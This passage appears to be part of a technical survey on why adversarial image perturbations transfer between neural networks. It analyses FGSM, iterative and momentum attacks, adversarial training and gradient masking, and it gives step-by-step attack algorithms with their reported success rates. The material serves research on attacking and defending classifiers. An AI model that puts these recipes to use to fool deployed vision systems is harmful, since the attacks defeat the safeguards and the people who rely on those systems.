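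FGSM also fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled ResNet-50, the source model that supplied the gradient. At least 5 per cent of the FGSM images therefore fooled VGG-16 but not ResNet-50, though VGG-16 may have misclassified some of them even without the perturbation. Gu and colleagues' formal definition of transfer requires an image to fool the source model, so it excludes all of these images.

### A chosen label changes the comparison

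The least-likely-class method has by far the lowest transfer rate of the three, but it differs from FGSM both in taking 20 steps and in aiming at a particular label. The three rates therefore don't establish that transfer declines steadily as attacks get stronger. The table counts any error on the target model, even if the predicted label isn't the one the attack aimed at, but the chosen label still determines the direction of the perturbation.

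A one-step version of the same attack, called Step-LL, helps separate the two differences. It takes a single step of ε toward the least likely label. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured its transfer on 10,000 images at almost exactly the same budget (16/256 on a scale from 0 to 1), again counting every image. Their networks included an Inception v3 and an Inception v4. The table compares their figures with the 2016 ones, averaged over networks A and B.

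| Error rate on the target, all images | v3 → v4 | v4 → v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the true label, 1 step (FGSM) | 46.5% | 49.0% |
| Away from the true label, 20 steps (basic iterative) | 42.5% | 44.5% |
| Toward the least likely label, 1 step (Step-LL) | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Toward the least likely label, 20 steps | 28.0% | 30.5% |

The two papers used different trained copies of the networks and different samples of images, so gaps of a point or two are not informative, but larger gaps are. Aiming at a label reduces transfer by 5 to 7 points even with a single step. Going from 1 step to 20 reduces it by about 4 points if the attack only pushes away from the true label, and by 11 to 13 if it pushes toward the least likely one. Extra steps therefore reduce transfer more when the attack aims at a chosen label, probably because they add evidence for that label that is specific to one network.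 The 13 per cent from A to B doesn't measure the effect of iteration alone on an untargeted attack.

### The effect of ε on source and target

Kurakin and colleagues also varied the budget, using two Inception v3 networks with different random starting weights. The conditional transfer rate rose with ε for every attack they considered. They checked whether a change in the denominator explained the rise. Between ε = 8 and ε = 16, the number of images that fooled the source grew by less than 1 per cent, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20 per cent. The conditional rate must have risen by at least 19 per cent of its earlier value (1.20/1.01). If FGSM's rate was 56 per cent at ε = 16, it was no higher than about 47 per cent at ε = 8. The error rate over all images also rose with ε.

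The iterative attacks also take more steps at the larger budget, with T rising from 10 to 20. But FGSM takes one step at every budget and its transfer rose too, so a larger budget alone is enough to raise transfer.

White-box success follows the budget much less closely. These are the accuracies of ordinarily trained networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, under attacks computed on their own gradients. The network in the FGSM row had a shorter training run.

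| Accuracy under attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely-class (Step-LL) | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Basic iterative | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Step-LL fools the network less often at a budget of 16 than at 8. Accuracy rises by 2.3 points over 50,000 images, so the network correctly labels at least 1,150 images at the larger budget that it mislabelled at the smaller one. Chance would explain only a few tenths of a point in a sample this large. A deeper Inception network gave the same pattern (33.5, 30.0, 30.0 and 31.6 per cent). Accuracy could never rise with ε if each image had a single threshold distance, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account. Liu and colleagues had seen a target model's labels flip back in this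 way as one photograph was perturbed further, and here the same thing happens on the source model across many images.

Accuracy under FGSM falls each time the budget increases, but by only 4 points in total as the budget grows eightfold. Kurakin and colleagues' other paper of that year, "Adversarial examples in the physical world", tested larger values of ε and found that accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly flat up to 32. It then fell toward zero at 128, where the perturbation makes the photographs unrecognisable even to people.

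Raising the budget from 8 to 16 therefore helps a one-step attack little on the source model, but at least a fifth more images transfer. The white-box curve is a poor guide to how large a budget a transfer attack can use.

### Photographs of adversarial images

The physical-world paper contains a second comparison between one step and many, which tests adversarial images after they have been photographed instead of on a second network. Kurakin and colleagues printed the images on an office printer, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the cropped photographs back to the same Inception v3 network. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network labelled correctly after this process, so a low rate means that most of the attacks survived.

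| Destruction rate, top-1 | Random images, ε = 2 | Random images, ε = 16 | Preselected images, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 82.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The attacks rank in the same order as they do for transfer, and a larger budget again helps. Each test used 102 images or fewer, so the individual rates are imprecise, but the gaps between attacks at ε = 16 are large. Blurring, added noise and JPEG compression also undid more of the iterative examples, as many as 80 to 90 per cent. Changes in brightness or contrast undid less than 5 per cent of the FGSM and basic iterative images.

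For the tests in the right-hand column, Kurakin and colleagues used only images that the network mislabelled with a probability of at least 0.8 before printing. As expected, FGSM's errors on these images survived printing and photographing better than its errors on random images, but the iterative attacks' errors survived less well. The paper's explanation is that iterative methods reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" among pixel values, which a camera then disturbs.

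The finding that one step transfers better than many seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's result that higher confidence on the source model improves transfer. But their attack can increase confidence by changing the original image more, while I-FGSM has to increase it within a fixed perturbation budget.

### Overfitting as a first guess

Kurakin and colleagues were more cautious about transfer between networks in the body of their paper than in the abstract. They wrote that there "might be an inverse relationship" between how well an attack fools its source network and how well it transfers. They had not studied this further, but suggested one possible explanation, that iterative methods overfit to the parameters of a specific network. Dong and colleagues developed this explanation further the following year.

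The 2016 experiments provide little evidence about how iteration count affects transfer. At ε = 16 they test only 1 and 20 iterations, and the step size changes from 16 to 1 at the same time. The iterative images also do not always reach the edge of the ε-ball, so they may be closer to the originals than the one-step images are. The inverse relationship rests on only three attacks, one of which has a different aim from the others.

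Tramèr and colleagues measured how far the later steps depart from the first. On an ordinary Inception v3, they compared the perturbations from a one-step and a multi-step attack on the same image and found an average cosine similarity of 0.13. The two perturbations therefore point in largely different directions, whereas they would coincide if the loss were linear across the ε-ball. This difference is necessary for overfitting but does not prove it.

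### The inference of indirect robustness

The transfer result mattered in 2016 because it seemed to make up for a weakness in adversarial training, a defence that adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to a network's training data. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 this way using Step-LL, which raised its accuracy under that attack at ε = 16 from 29.5 to 73.9 per cent. The training gave almost no protection against attacks with many steps. Accuracy was 1.5 per cent under the iterative least-likely-class method and 23.2 per cent under the basic iterative method, compared with 25.9 per cent for the undefended network under the latter.

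The paper argues that the defence could still help against an attacker who has no access to the network and so has to rely on transfer. The trained network resists one-step examples, which transfer well, and the iterative examples that would defeat it are less likely to transfer. The paper calls this "indirect robustness".

Both halves of the argument are weaker than they look. Counted over all images, examples made with the basic iterative method caused errors on 46 per cent of images when transferred between undefended networks, less than 5 points below FGSM. Iterative examples were less likely to transfer, but that was a weak basis for a defence. The claim that the defended network resisted one-step attacks rested on tests that used that network's own gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that it did not hold for gradients from other networks.

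The same adversarially trained network mislabels 22.0 per cent of unaltered photographs. Step-LL examples computed from its own gradients raised its error rate to only 26.6 per cent, while those computed on three undefended networks raised it to between 35.2 and 36.3 per cent. The attack was therefore more effective without access to the defended network's weights than with it.

The cause is gradient masking, in which a network's gradient stops being a useful guide to its weaknesses. Training against one-step attacks had made the network's loss curve sharply around each photograph, so a single step along its gradient was no longer an effective attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss Step-LL reached was 19 per cent of the loss an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7 per cent on the defended one. The defended network still had weaknesses, and attackers could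 find them using gradients from other networks.

FGSM attacks were the strongest in a set of transfer attacks that also included I-FGSM and PGD, raising the defended network's error rate to as much as 40.8 per cent. This result independently supports the 2016 ranking, but removes the reassurance that Kurakin and colleagues had drawn from it.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues trained models on adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks. This lowered the worst transfer error of their best model, an Inception ResNet v2, to 27.0 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent on unaltered images. The model was still vulnerable to iterative attacks on its own gradients, but they considered such attacks a concern only to the extent that the attacks transfer. In a note added in April 2020, they reported that a newer transfer attack had cut the model's accuracy to 22 per cent at ε = 16. The defence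 had relied on the low transfer of iterative attacks, which was a property of the attacks available in 2017.

### A random step before the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues also invented a one-step attack that gets around gradient masking. It first moves every pixel value by α in a random direction, then takes the gradient at the new point and spends the rest of the budget on it:

x′ = x + α · r

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓJ(x′, y))

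Here r is a list of random signs, and they call the attack R+FGSM. The variant they tested most, R+Step-LL, steps toward the least likely label instead, with α = 8 and ε = 16, and still needs only one gradient.

They report that the randomised examples transfer "at a much lower rate" than plain Step-LL examples. Averages over their tables show that the difference depends heavily on the source network. In the table, a "defended" network is one adversarially trained on its own Step-LL examples.

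| Mean top-1 error rate | Step-LL | R+Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, three undefended networks | 60.2% | 68.9% |
| White-box, two defended networks | 24.0% | 51.2% |
| Undefended → undefended | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| Undefended → defended | 33.2% | 28.8% |
| Defended → undefended | 32.7% | 25.0% |
| Defended → defended | 30.8% | 29.6% |

Between undefended networks, the transfer rate falls by about 2 points. With 10,000 images, that is more than chance would explain, but it is hardly "much lower". The white-box rate for the same networks rises by nearly 9 points. Even without a second gradient step, attacks do better on the source and worse on the target, which is the 2016 pattern on a smaller scale.

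Some of the loss in transfer may come from using part of the budget on noise. With α = ε/2 and ε = 16, R+Step-LL moves each pixel value by 8 in a random direction, then by 8 according to the gradient. If the two moves agree, the value ends 16 away from its original. If they disagree, which happens for about half the values, it returns to its original. The perturbation is therefore 8 · sign(gradient) + 8 · r, where each entry of r is randomly +1 or −1. In the linear account, the random part adds almost nothing to the target's loss because its effects cancel. To a first approximation, R+Step-LL at ε = 16 is therefore an attack with ε = 8 plus noise.

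Kurakin and colleagues' budget curve gives an idea of how much that should reduce transfer. If going from 8 to 16 adds at least 20 per cent to the number of transferred images, going back to 8 removes at least a sixth of them. The undefended networks mislabel about 20 per cent of unaltered photographs, so the attack accounts for roughly 19 of Step-LL's 39.6 points. A sixth of 19 is about 3 points, and the observed loss was 2.2. The ratio comes from other networks and a slightly different count, but the estimate suggests that the noise accounts for the whole loss between undefended networks.

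The same estimate is far too low when the source is a defended network, where the errors due to the attack drop by more than 60 per cent, from about 12 points to between 4 and 5. A change in the gradient itself seems more likely to explain this than the halved budget alone. Away from the original photograph, a defended network's gradient becomes much more effective at causing errors in that network (its white-box error rate more than doubles), but apparently less effective at causing them in other networks. The halved budget could still conceivably account for the whole drop, because the budget curve gives only a minimum and comes from ordinary networks.

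A plain Step-LL attack with ε = 8 between the same networks would separate the two causes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, ran the equivalent control for adversarial training with FGSM on small colour photographs. Other researchers had found that such training worked better with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a random start shortens the perturbation on average. With ε = 8 and the recommended step of 10, its L2 length matches that of plain FGSM with a step of about 7. They then trained networks using plain FGSM with a step of 7. Under a strong 50-step attack, these networks kept an accuracy of 45.4 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent for networks trained with the random start and 36.4 per cent for those trained using plain FGSM with a full step of 8. The random start had therefore helped only by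 shortening the perturbation. This result makes the budget explanation for Tramèr and colleagues' undefended networks more plausible but does not settle it, because the experiment measured the robustness of trained networks, not transfer.

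## 2017 to 2018: Momentum and the overfitting explanation

Kurakin and colleagues had mentioned overfitting as a possible reason why many-step attacks transfer poorly, and Dong and colleagues built an attack around the idea. If I-FGSM transfers badly because it follows one network's gradient too closely at every step, an attack that combines gradients from several steps should transfer better. Their attack, MI-FGSM, does this with momentum, a standard technique for training neural networks in which each update follows a running total of past gradients.

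### MI-FGSM step by step

The attack takes an image x with true label y, a budget ε, an iteration count T and a decay factor μ, which sets the weight of past gradients.

1. Set the step size to α = ε/T, the starting image to x′₀ = x and the running total to g₀ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y) at the current image.
3. Divide the gradient by its L1 norm and add it to the running total: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y)‖₁
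4. Move every pixel value by α along the sign of the total: x′ₜ₊₁ = x′ₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken T steps, and return x′_T.

The division in step 3 keeps one very large gradient from outweighing the others in the running total, since gradient size varies between iterations. I-FGSM doesn't need this division because it uses only the gradient's sign.

Suppose that one pixel value has scaled gradient entries of +3, −1, +2 and −1 over four steps. I-FGSM moves it up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM has running totals of 3, 2, 4 and 3. It moves the value up four times, and the value ends 4α from its start. (In a real attack the two images would soon differ, and so would their gradients.)

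With μ = 0, MI-FGSM is the same as I-FGSM. With μ = 1, it gives all gradients so far equal weight, and above 1 the oldest gradients count most. At μ = 2, the first gradient has more weight than all later ones combined, so the attack mostly repeats the first step and comes close to FGSM. Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 with Inception v3 as the source. Transfer to each of three other networks had a single peak near μ = 1. Summing the gradients with roughly equal weight therefore transferred better than using only the newest gradient or letting the first one dominate.

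### One step, ten steps and ten steps with momentum

The main experiment uses seven ImageNet networks. Four had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. Tramèr and colleagues had trained the other three on adversarial examples from other models as a defense. Dong and colleagues chose 1,000 photographs that all seven networks label correctly, so the errors they count are caused by the attack. They set ε = 16, T = 10 and μ = 1.

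From Inception v3 to Inception v4, the transfer success rate was 28.2 per cent for FGSM, 22.8 per cent for I-FGSM and 48.8 per cent for MI-FGSM. On Inception v3 itself, FGSM succeeded 72.3 per cent of the time, while I-FGSM and MI-FGSM succeeded every time.

In the 2016 results, the iterative attack often failed on its own source model, which left open whether that failure explained its weaker transfer. In these figures, I-FGSM almost never fails on the source, yet FGSM still transfers better, by an average of 4.4 points over the 12 pairs of different undefended networks.

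I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM on some pairs, however. It reached 35.8 per cent from Inception v4 to Inception v3, where FGSM reached 32.7, and 37.8 per cent from Inception ResNet v2 to Inception v3, where FGSM reached 32.6. With 1,000 images, the three-point gap on the first pair could be chance if taken alone, but *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) later made nearly the same comparison. The table gives means over the 12 pairs of undefended networks. Yin and colleagues used ResNet-101 in place of ResNet-152.

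| | Dong and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Steps of the iterative attacks | 10 of size 1.6 | 18 or 19 of size 1 | 10 of size 1.6 |
| Images | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| FGSM | 28.6% | 23.9% | 33.4% |
| I-FGSM | 24.2% | 15.6% | 30.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 52.4% | 41.4% | 58.3% |
| Pairs in which I-FGSM beats FGSM | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Both exceptions recur in the 2020 data with larger gaps (43.8 against 39.4 per cent, and 46.1 against 37.6), so they are probably real. They are absent from the 2018 data, where I-FGSM took nearly twice as many steps. This would be expected if I-FGSM's transfer keeps falling as T grows. The smaller budget and different photographs also lowered the rates, but they can't easily explain why the ranking of the two methods changed. Between the 2017 and 2018 experiments, the transfer rate from Inception ResNet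 v2 to Inception v3 fell by 8 points for FGSM and by almost 16 for I-FGSM.

An appendix to the 2017 paper repeats the comparison with an L2 budget. Among the undefended networks, the one-step advantage disappears. One step transfers at a mean rate of 42.5 per cent and ten steps at 42.3 per cent, and each has the higher rate in six of the 12 pairs. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' results at equal RMSD. Against the three defended networks, one step still transfers better, at 33.3 per cent compared with 21.9 per cent for ten steps.

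### Success against iteration count

Dong and colleagues also ran I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on Inception v3 at every iteration count from 1 to 10. At T = 1, both attacks are identical to FGSM. As T increases, I-FGSM's transfer to the three other undefended networks gradually declines, while MI-FGSM's rises well above its starting point and stays high. With Inception v4 as the target, both attacks start at about 28 per cent, and by T = 10 I-FGSM has fallen to about 23 per cent and MI-FGSM has risen to about 49 per cent.

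The decline in I-FGSM's transfer is much better evidence than the 2016 comparison because the experiment sets α = ε/T and reports a result for every iteration count T from 1 to 10. But the results come from a single source model, and the total change to each image may still shrink as T grows.

Dong and colleagues concluded that momentum preserves transfer as the number of iterations grows, but they tested only up to ten iterations, which is too few to establish this. Yin and colleagues tested up to 20, again from Inception v3 to Inception v4 at ε = 16. They report that transfer falls with more iterations for I-FGSM, for MI-FGSM and for their own attack, which replaces momentum with the Adam optimiser. MI-FGSM's transfer rate must rise before it falls, since it was 54.3 per cent at ten iterations, compared with 32.1 per cent for single-step FGSM.

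In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) repeated the sweep of T from 1 to 20 with VGG-16 as the source and 10,000 images. I-FGSM examples again transferred less well as T grew. The momentum attacks improved at first, but their best iteration counts varied. One that starts with a precomputed running total peaked at T = 5. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby points, was still improving at T = 20.

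### Underfitting, overfitting and the comparison with training

FGSM treats the loss as linear, which is a poor approximation at ε = 16, so its single step misses many of the source model's weaknesses. Dong and colleagues call this underfitting. I-FGSM corrects its direction at every step and soon reaches a local maximum, a point where any small move lowers the source model's loss. If other networks have no maximum there, the image has overfitted to the source. Dong and colleagues connect such maxima with the hole that Liu and colleagues had mapped in VGG-16's decision region, and argue that momentum carries the image past small maxima.

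In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) spelled out the parallel between computing an adversarial example and training a network. The adversarial image corresponds to the weights that training adjusts, the source model to the training data, and the target models to the test data. Transfer corresponds to generalisation, which is how well a trained network does on data it has not seen. Attacking one source model is like training on a single example, so overfitting is to be expected.

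The comparison with training suggests three remedies: a better optimiser, more data, and data augmentation, which alters the training examples at random. Momentum and Adam are better optimisers. When Yin and colleagues used Adam, the transfer rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4 rose from 54.3 to 60.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues used Nesterov momentum, which computes each gradient slightly ahead of the current image, in the direction of the running total. With the same number of iterations, from 4 to 16, this method transferred better than MI-FGSM. When they also averaged the gradient over five copies of the image at different brightness levels, a form of augmentation, the rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4 rose from 52.6 to 76.0 per cent.

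The remedies work, which is good evidence that the comparison with training a network is useful, but the comparison only partly fits the iteration curves. An underfitted network does badly on both training and test data, and a little more training improves both. I-FGSM transfers best after its first step, so the supposed underfitting appears only on the source model. MI-FGSM looks more like ordinary training because its transfer rises before it falls.

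White-box success is also a poor measure of how closely an adversarial image fits its source model. At T = 10, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both have white-box success rates near 100 per cent, although MI-FGSM transfers about twice as often. Showing overfitting directly would require evidence that the source model's loss keeps rising while transfer falls. The iteration curves of 2017 and 2020 plot success rates instead of loss, and success rates can't rise past 100 per cent.

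Dong and colleagues measured how much the attack's direction changes between steps by computing the cosine similarity of successive updates on Inception v3, averaged over 1,000 images. The similarity was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM, which they take as a sign that momentum helps the image escape poor local maxima. But most of the similarity follows from the algorithm. With μ = 1, the running total at step 10 is the total at step 9 plus one new gradient, so their signs will mostly agree whatever the loss surface looks like. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the attack, but not that I-FGSM gets stuck in poor local maxima. Dong and colleagues also mention that steadier steps may help transfer by producing a perturbation with a larger L2 norm.

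### Random resizing as a test of the explanation

Xie and colleagues used data augmentation. Before computing each gradient, their attack resizes the current image, with probability p, from 299 pixels a side to a random size between 299 and 329. It then pads the image with zeros to 330 pixels a side, placing it at random within the frame. The source model therefore seldom receives the same input twice, and a perturbation that works only at one alignment of pixels does little to raise the loss. With p = 0, the attack is plain I-FGSM.

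At p = 0.5, resizing raised I-FGSM's mean transfer between undefended networks from 15.6 to 36.9 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent for FGSM. Adding resizing to MI-FGSM raised its mean from 41.4 to 65.3 per cent. White-box success stayed above 95 per cent in every case. Against the three defended networks, I-FGSM with resizing averaged 6.6 per cent and FGSM averaged 7.4 per cent, so resizing alone did not eliminate the one-step method's advantage.

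When the attack uses six source models at once, raising the resizing probability p from 0 to 1 makes it fool the sources less often and the held-out model more often. With Inception v3 held out, plain I-FGSM succeeds 96.6 per cent of the time on the sources and 43.7 per cent on Inception v3. With resizing at p = 0.5, the rates are 88.9 and 69.9 per cent. This matches the overfitting explanation, which predicts that an attack fitted less closely to its sources will transfer better.

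Xie and colleagues also varied the iteration count from 15 to 31 with α = 1 and ε = 15, so every pixel value could reach the edge of its allowed range at every count. Transfer of I-FGSM with resizing kept rising with more steps. With momentum added, it kept rising on undefended targets but not on defended ones. These increases contrast with plain I-FGSM's decline in 2017 and suggest that extra steps don't reduce transfer once something prevents overfitting. However, these runs also used six source models and did not include plain I-FGSM, so it is unclear whether the resizing or the extra sources removed the decline.

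A later experiment suggests that augmentation does not improve transfer from every source model. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran MI-FGSM with and without random resizing at ε = 16 and T = 10, and averaged transfer over four ordinary target networks. Resizing raised the transfer rate from 44.0 to 58.6 per cent when the source was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0 to 65.7 per cent when the source was adversarially trained. As a candidate explanation, they propose that resizing moves the gradient away from its value at the actual image, which reduces transfer from any source model, but also averages out noise in the gradient. Adversarially trained networks have little of this noise, so they benefit less from the averaging. If this is right, augmentation helps by removing noise from an ordinary source model's gradient and does not improve poor transfer in general.

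### With several source models, many steps win

In the overfitting explanation, attacking more source models corresponds to training on more data. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of several networks and computed the cross-entropy loss from the average. They attacked three of the four undefended networks at once, with ε = 16 and ten steps, and tested the images on the fourth. The table compares the results with the mean success rate when each of the three networks is the only source.

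| Held-out target | FGSM, one source | FGSM, three sources | I-FGSM, one source | I-FGSM, three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 33.4% | 45.7% | 33.4% | 72.1% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 39.9% | 22.1% | 61.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 26.8% | 38.8% | 21.9% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.1% | 35.9% | 19.4% | 43.5% |
| Mean | 28.6% | 40.1% | 24.2% | 57.8% |

Adding source networks raises the success rate of FGSM by about 11 points and that of I-FGSM by about 34. I-FGSM goes from 4 points behind FGSM to 18 points ahead, without momentum or any other change to its steps. It also stays ahead when the attack averages the networks' probabilities or losses instead of their logits. The advantage of single-step attacks between undefended networks under an L∞ budget therefore depended on using only one source network.

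This result supports the overfitting explanation better than the cosine similarities do, because it changes the "training data" but not the attack. An image that has to fool three networks at once can't rely on a peculiarity of one of them, so additional steps exploit weaknesses that the networks share. MI-FGSM still adds a great deal, with a mean of 78.8 per cent from three sources.

The reversal is smaller for defended targets. With the other six networks as sources, I-FGSM with 20 steps fooled the three defended networks 18.6, 18.7 and 9.9 per cent of the time, compared with 15.4, 15.0 and 6.4 per cent for FGSM. Under an L2 budget, adding sources did not reliably make many steps better than one. Even with six sources, one step fooled all three defended networks and ResNet-152 more often than 20 steps did. On the defended version of Inception ResNet v2, one step succeeded 32.4 per cent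 of the time and 20 steps succeeded 19.9 per cent of the time.

### Budgets from 1 to 40

Dong and colleagues also varied the budget from 1 to 40, with Inception v3 as the source and ResNet-152 as the target. The two iterative attacks soon reach a 100 per cent success rate on the source model and stay there as the budget grows. FGSM's white-box success falls at large budgets, because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide that far away, but its transfer to ResNet-152 keeps rising. A large step in a fixed direction can overshoot a region that the source model misclassifies and still push more images across the target model's boundary.

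"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" reports that transfer grows roughly linearly with ε for FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, and fastest for MI-FGSM. An attacker using momentum can therefore reach a given transfer rate with a smaller perturbation.

The iterative attacks use α = 1 at every budget, so the number of steps grows in proportion to ε, and their curves mix the effects of budget and step count. If extra steps reduce I-FGSM's transfer, the larger budget helps more than its curve shows. FGSM takes one step at every budget, so only its curve isolates the effect of ε.

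Yin and colleagues kept T at 10 and varied ε from 1 to 30, with Inception v4 as the target. Transfer still rose steadily for I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, so the increase does not depend on adding steps. The slopes of the two plots are not comparable, because the targets differ and the 2020 attack's step size grows with the budget.

### How ε = 16 and T = 10 became customary

Google Brain organised a competition on adversarial attacks and defences for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference (now NeurIPS). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Entrants submitted attacks and defences as programs. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 unpublished photographs and gave the altered images to the defences. They drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch of 100 photographs. An attack had 500 seconds per batch, and its score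 was the share of wrong labels across all images and defences.

Dong and colleagues' team won the untargeted track, which had 91 entries, with a score of 0.782. They used MI-FGSM with T = 10 and μ = 1 to attack eight networks at once. The organisers' FGSM baseline scored 0.346, but the winning entry added several source models and many steps as well as momentum. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, scored 0.777 without momentum, using repeated sign steps on several networks and random geometric distortions of the image. Huang's attack succeeded 34 per cent of the time against the hardest defence, compared with 14 per cent for the winning entry.

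The winning program took a median of 423 seconds per batch. Doubling the number of steps on the same eight networks would probably have exceeded the time limit, so that limit, as well as the shape of the transfer curve, may have influenced the choice of T = 10. The budget of 16 was the competition's maximum, and the average budget was 10.

Later researchers adopted both the budget and the iteration count, often along with the 1,000 photographs that the competition's organisers had released for development. Lin and colleagues state that they follow Dong and colleagues' settings, with ε = 16 and α = 1.6. They print T = 16, presumably a slip for 10, since their algorithm sets α = ε/T. Zhang and colleagues trace the default of ten iterations directly to MI-FGSM. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still cited "common practice" for these settings in untargeted attacks, though they ran targeted attacks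 for 300 steps. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) also uses the competition's photographs, with ε = 16 and ten iterations.

Researchers have moved away from the customary budget more than from the customary iteration count. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a move to budgets of 8 and even 4, because strong attacks now succeed fairly easily at 16, and uses 4 as its main setting.

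Using the same settings across papers makes results easier to compare, but it favours some attacks over others. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with VGG-16 as the source, the mean transfer rate at T = 10 was 36.1 per cent for I-FGSM and 55.6 per cent for MI-FGSM, a gap of 19.5 points. With the best settings they found for each attack, the rates were 51.6 and 56.7 per cent, a gap of 5.1 points. I-FGSM's best setting was probably one step or close to it, since its transfer rate fell as T increased. Most of momentum's apparent advantage in the T = 10 comparison therefore came from running I-FGSM for ten steps.

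## 2018 to 2023: Competing explanations for the loss of transfer

The term "overfitting" describes the loss of transfer by analogy and doesn't identify what changes in the perturbation as T grows. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers proposed more specific causes. Later steps may use gradients from images that no longer resemble photographs, the changed pixels may become dependent on one another, the perturbation may end up shorter, or the gradient may stop being useful once the source model is confidently wrong.

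### Gradients taken far from the clean image

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, ran I-FGSM on a ResNet-18 with T = 1 to 5 steps, ε = 16 and α = ε/T. They tested the images on three other convolutional networks and two transformers, ViT and Swin. Two steps were enough to fool ResNet-18 every time, but one step transferred better than four or five. Because the step lengths add up to 16 in every run, the researchers argued that the steps' directions must explain the difference, and that directions computed near the original photograph transfer better than those computed farther away.

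One explanation is that networks trained on the same photographs learn to rely on similar features, but an image halfway through an attack is unlike anything in the training data, and different networks may respond to it differently. Each step takes the image farther from the training data, so the source model's gradient increasingly reflects that model's own peculiarities.

If this is right, an attack should improve when its early steps get more of the budget. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried four decreasing schedules, in which the size of step i is proportional to ln(T − i), T − i, (T − i)² or e^(T−i), scaled so that the steps add up to ε. Mean transfer rose by 2.66, 2.75, 2.98 and 2.72 points respectively, but all four still did worse than FGSM and than I-FGSM with a few steps. The researchers attributed this to the last steps, which had become too small to have much effect.

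Under the exponential schedule, each step is about 0.37 times the one before, so the first step uses 63 per cent of the budget and the later steps, which share the other 37 per cent, can't undo it. Each pixel value with a nonzero first gradient entry therefore ends on the same side of its original as under FGSM, at a distance between 26 and 100 per cent of ε. The perturbation has the same sign as FGSM's almost everywhere but still transfers worse, so keeping the signs computed at the clean image is not enough to match FGSM's transfer.

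Zhang, Yao and Wang retested the schedules in 2024 with VGG-16 as the source and T = 10. Equal steps gave a mean transfer rate of 36.1 per cent, the logarithmic schedule 35.9, the linear one 35.7 and the exponential one 37.8. The best schedule, with steps proportional to 1/i^0.6, reached 38.4 per cent. I-FGSM with equal steps reached 51.6 per cent at its best iteration count, so shifting the budget toward the early steps recovered little of the loss.

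Zhang, Liu and colleagues got further with a method they call the dual example, which keeps two copies of the image:

1. Compute the source model's gradient at the first copy.
2. Average it with all the earlier gradients.
3. Move the first copy along the sign of the newest gradient.
4. Move the second copy along the sign of the average, and return this copy at the end.

Because the steps grow during the run, the first copy stays near the photograph for a long time and collects gradients there. The second copy then follows those gradients with large steps. In the version Zhang, Yao and Wang tested, the method raised I-FGSM's mean rate from 36.1 to 48.9 per cent with equal steps, and to 50.6 per cent with a logarithmic schedule.

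The gain could come from combining gradients rather than from collecting them near the photograph. An average of gradients has the same sign as their sum, so the second copy moves much as it would under MI-FGSM with μ = 1.

Another result from Zhang, Yao and Wang fits that reading better. They started MI-FGSM's running total of gradients at a precomputed value instead of zero. Computing that value over a few momentum steps from the clean photograph raised the mean rate from 55.6 to 60.7 per cent. Averaging the totals from five runs that began at random points in the ε-ball raised it to 64.4 per cent. If gradients become less useful away from the photograph, the random starts should have done worse, although averaging several runs also uses more gradients.

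A direct test of the drift explanation would compare the source model's gradient with the target model's at every intermediate image. The explanation predicts that the two gradients agree less and less along the path, so it would be wrong if their agreement held steady while transfer fell.

### Interactions between pixels

Suppose changing one pixel value raises the source model's loss by 1, changing another also raises it by 1, and changing both raises it by 3. The extra 1 is the interaction between the two changes. A perturbation that relies heavily on interactions works only on networks that combine the same pixels in the same way, so it may transfer badly.

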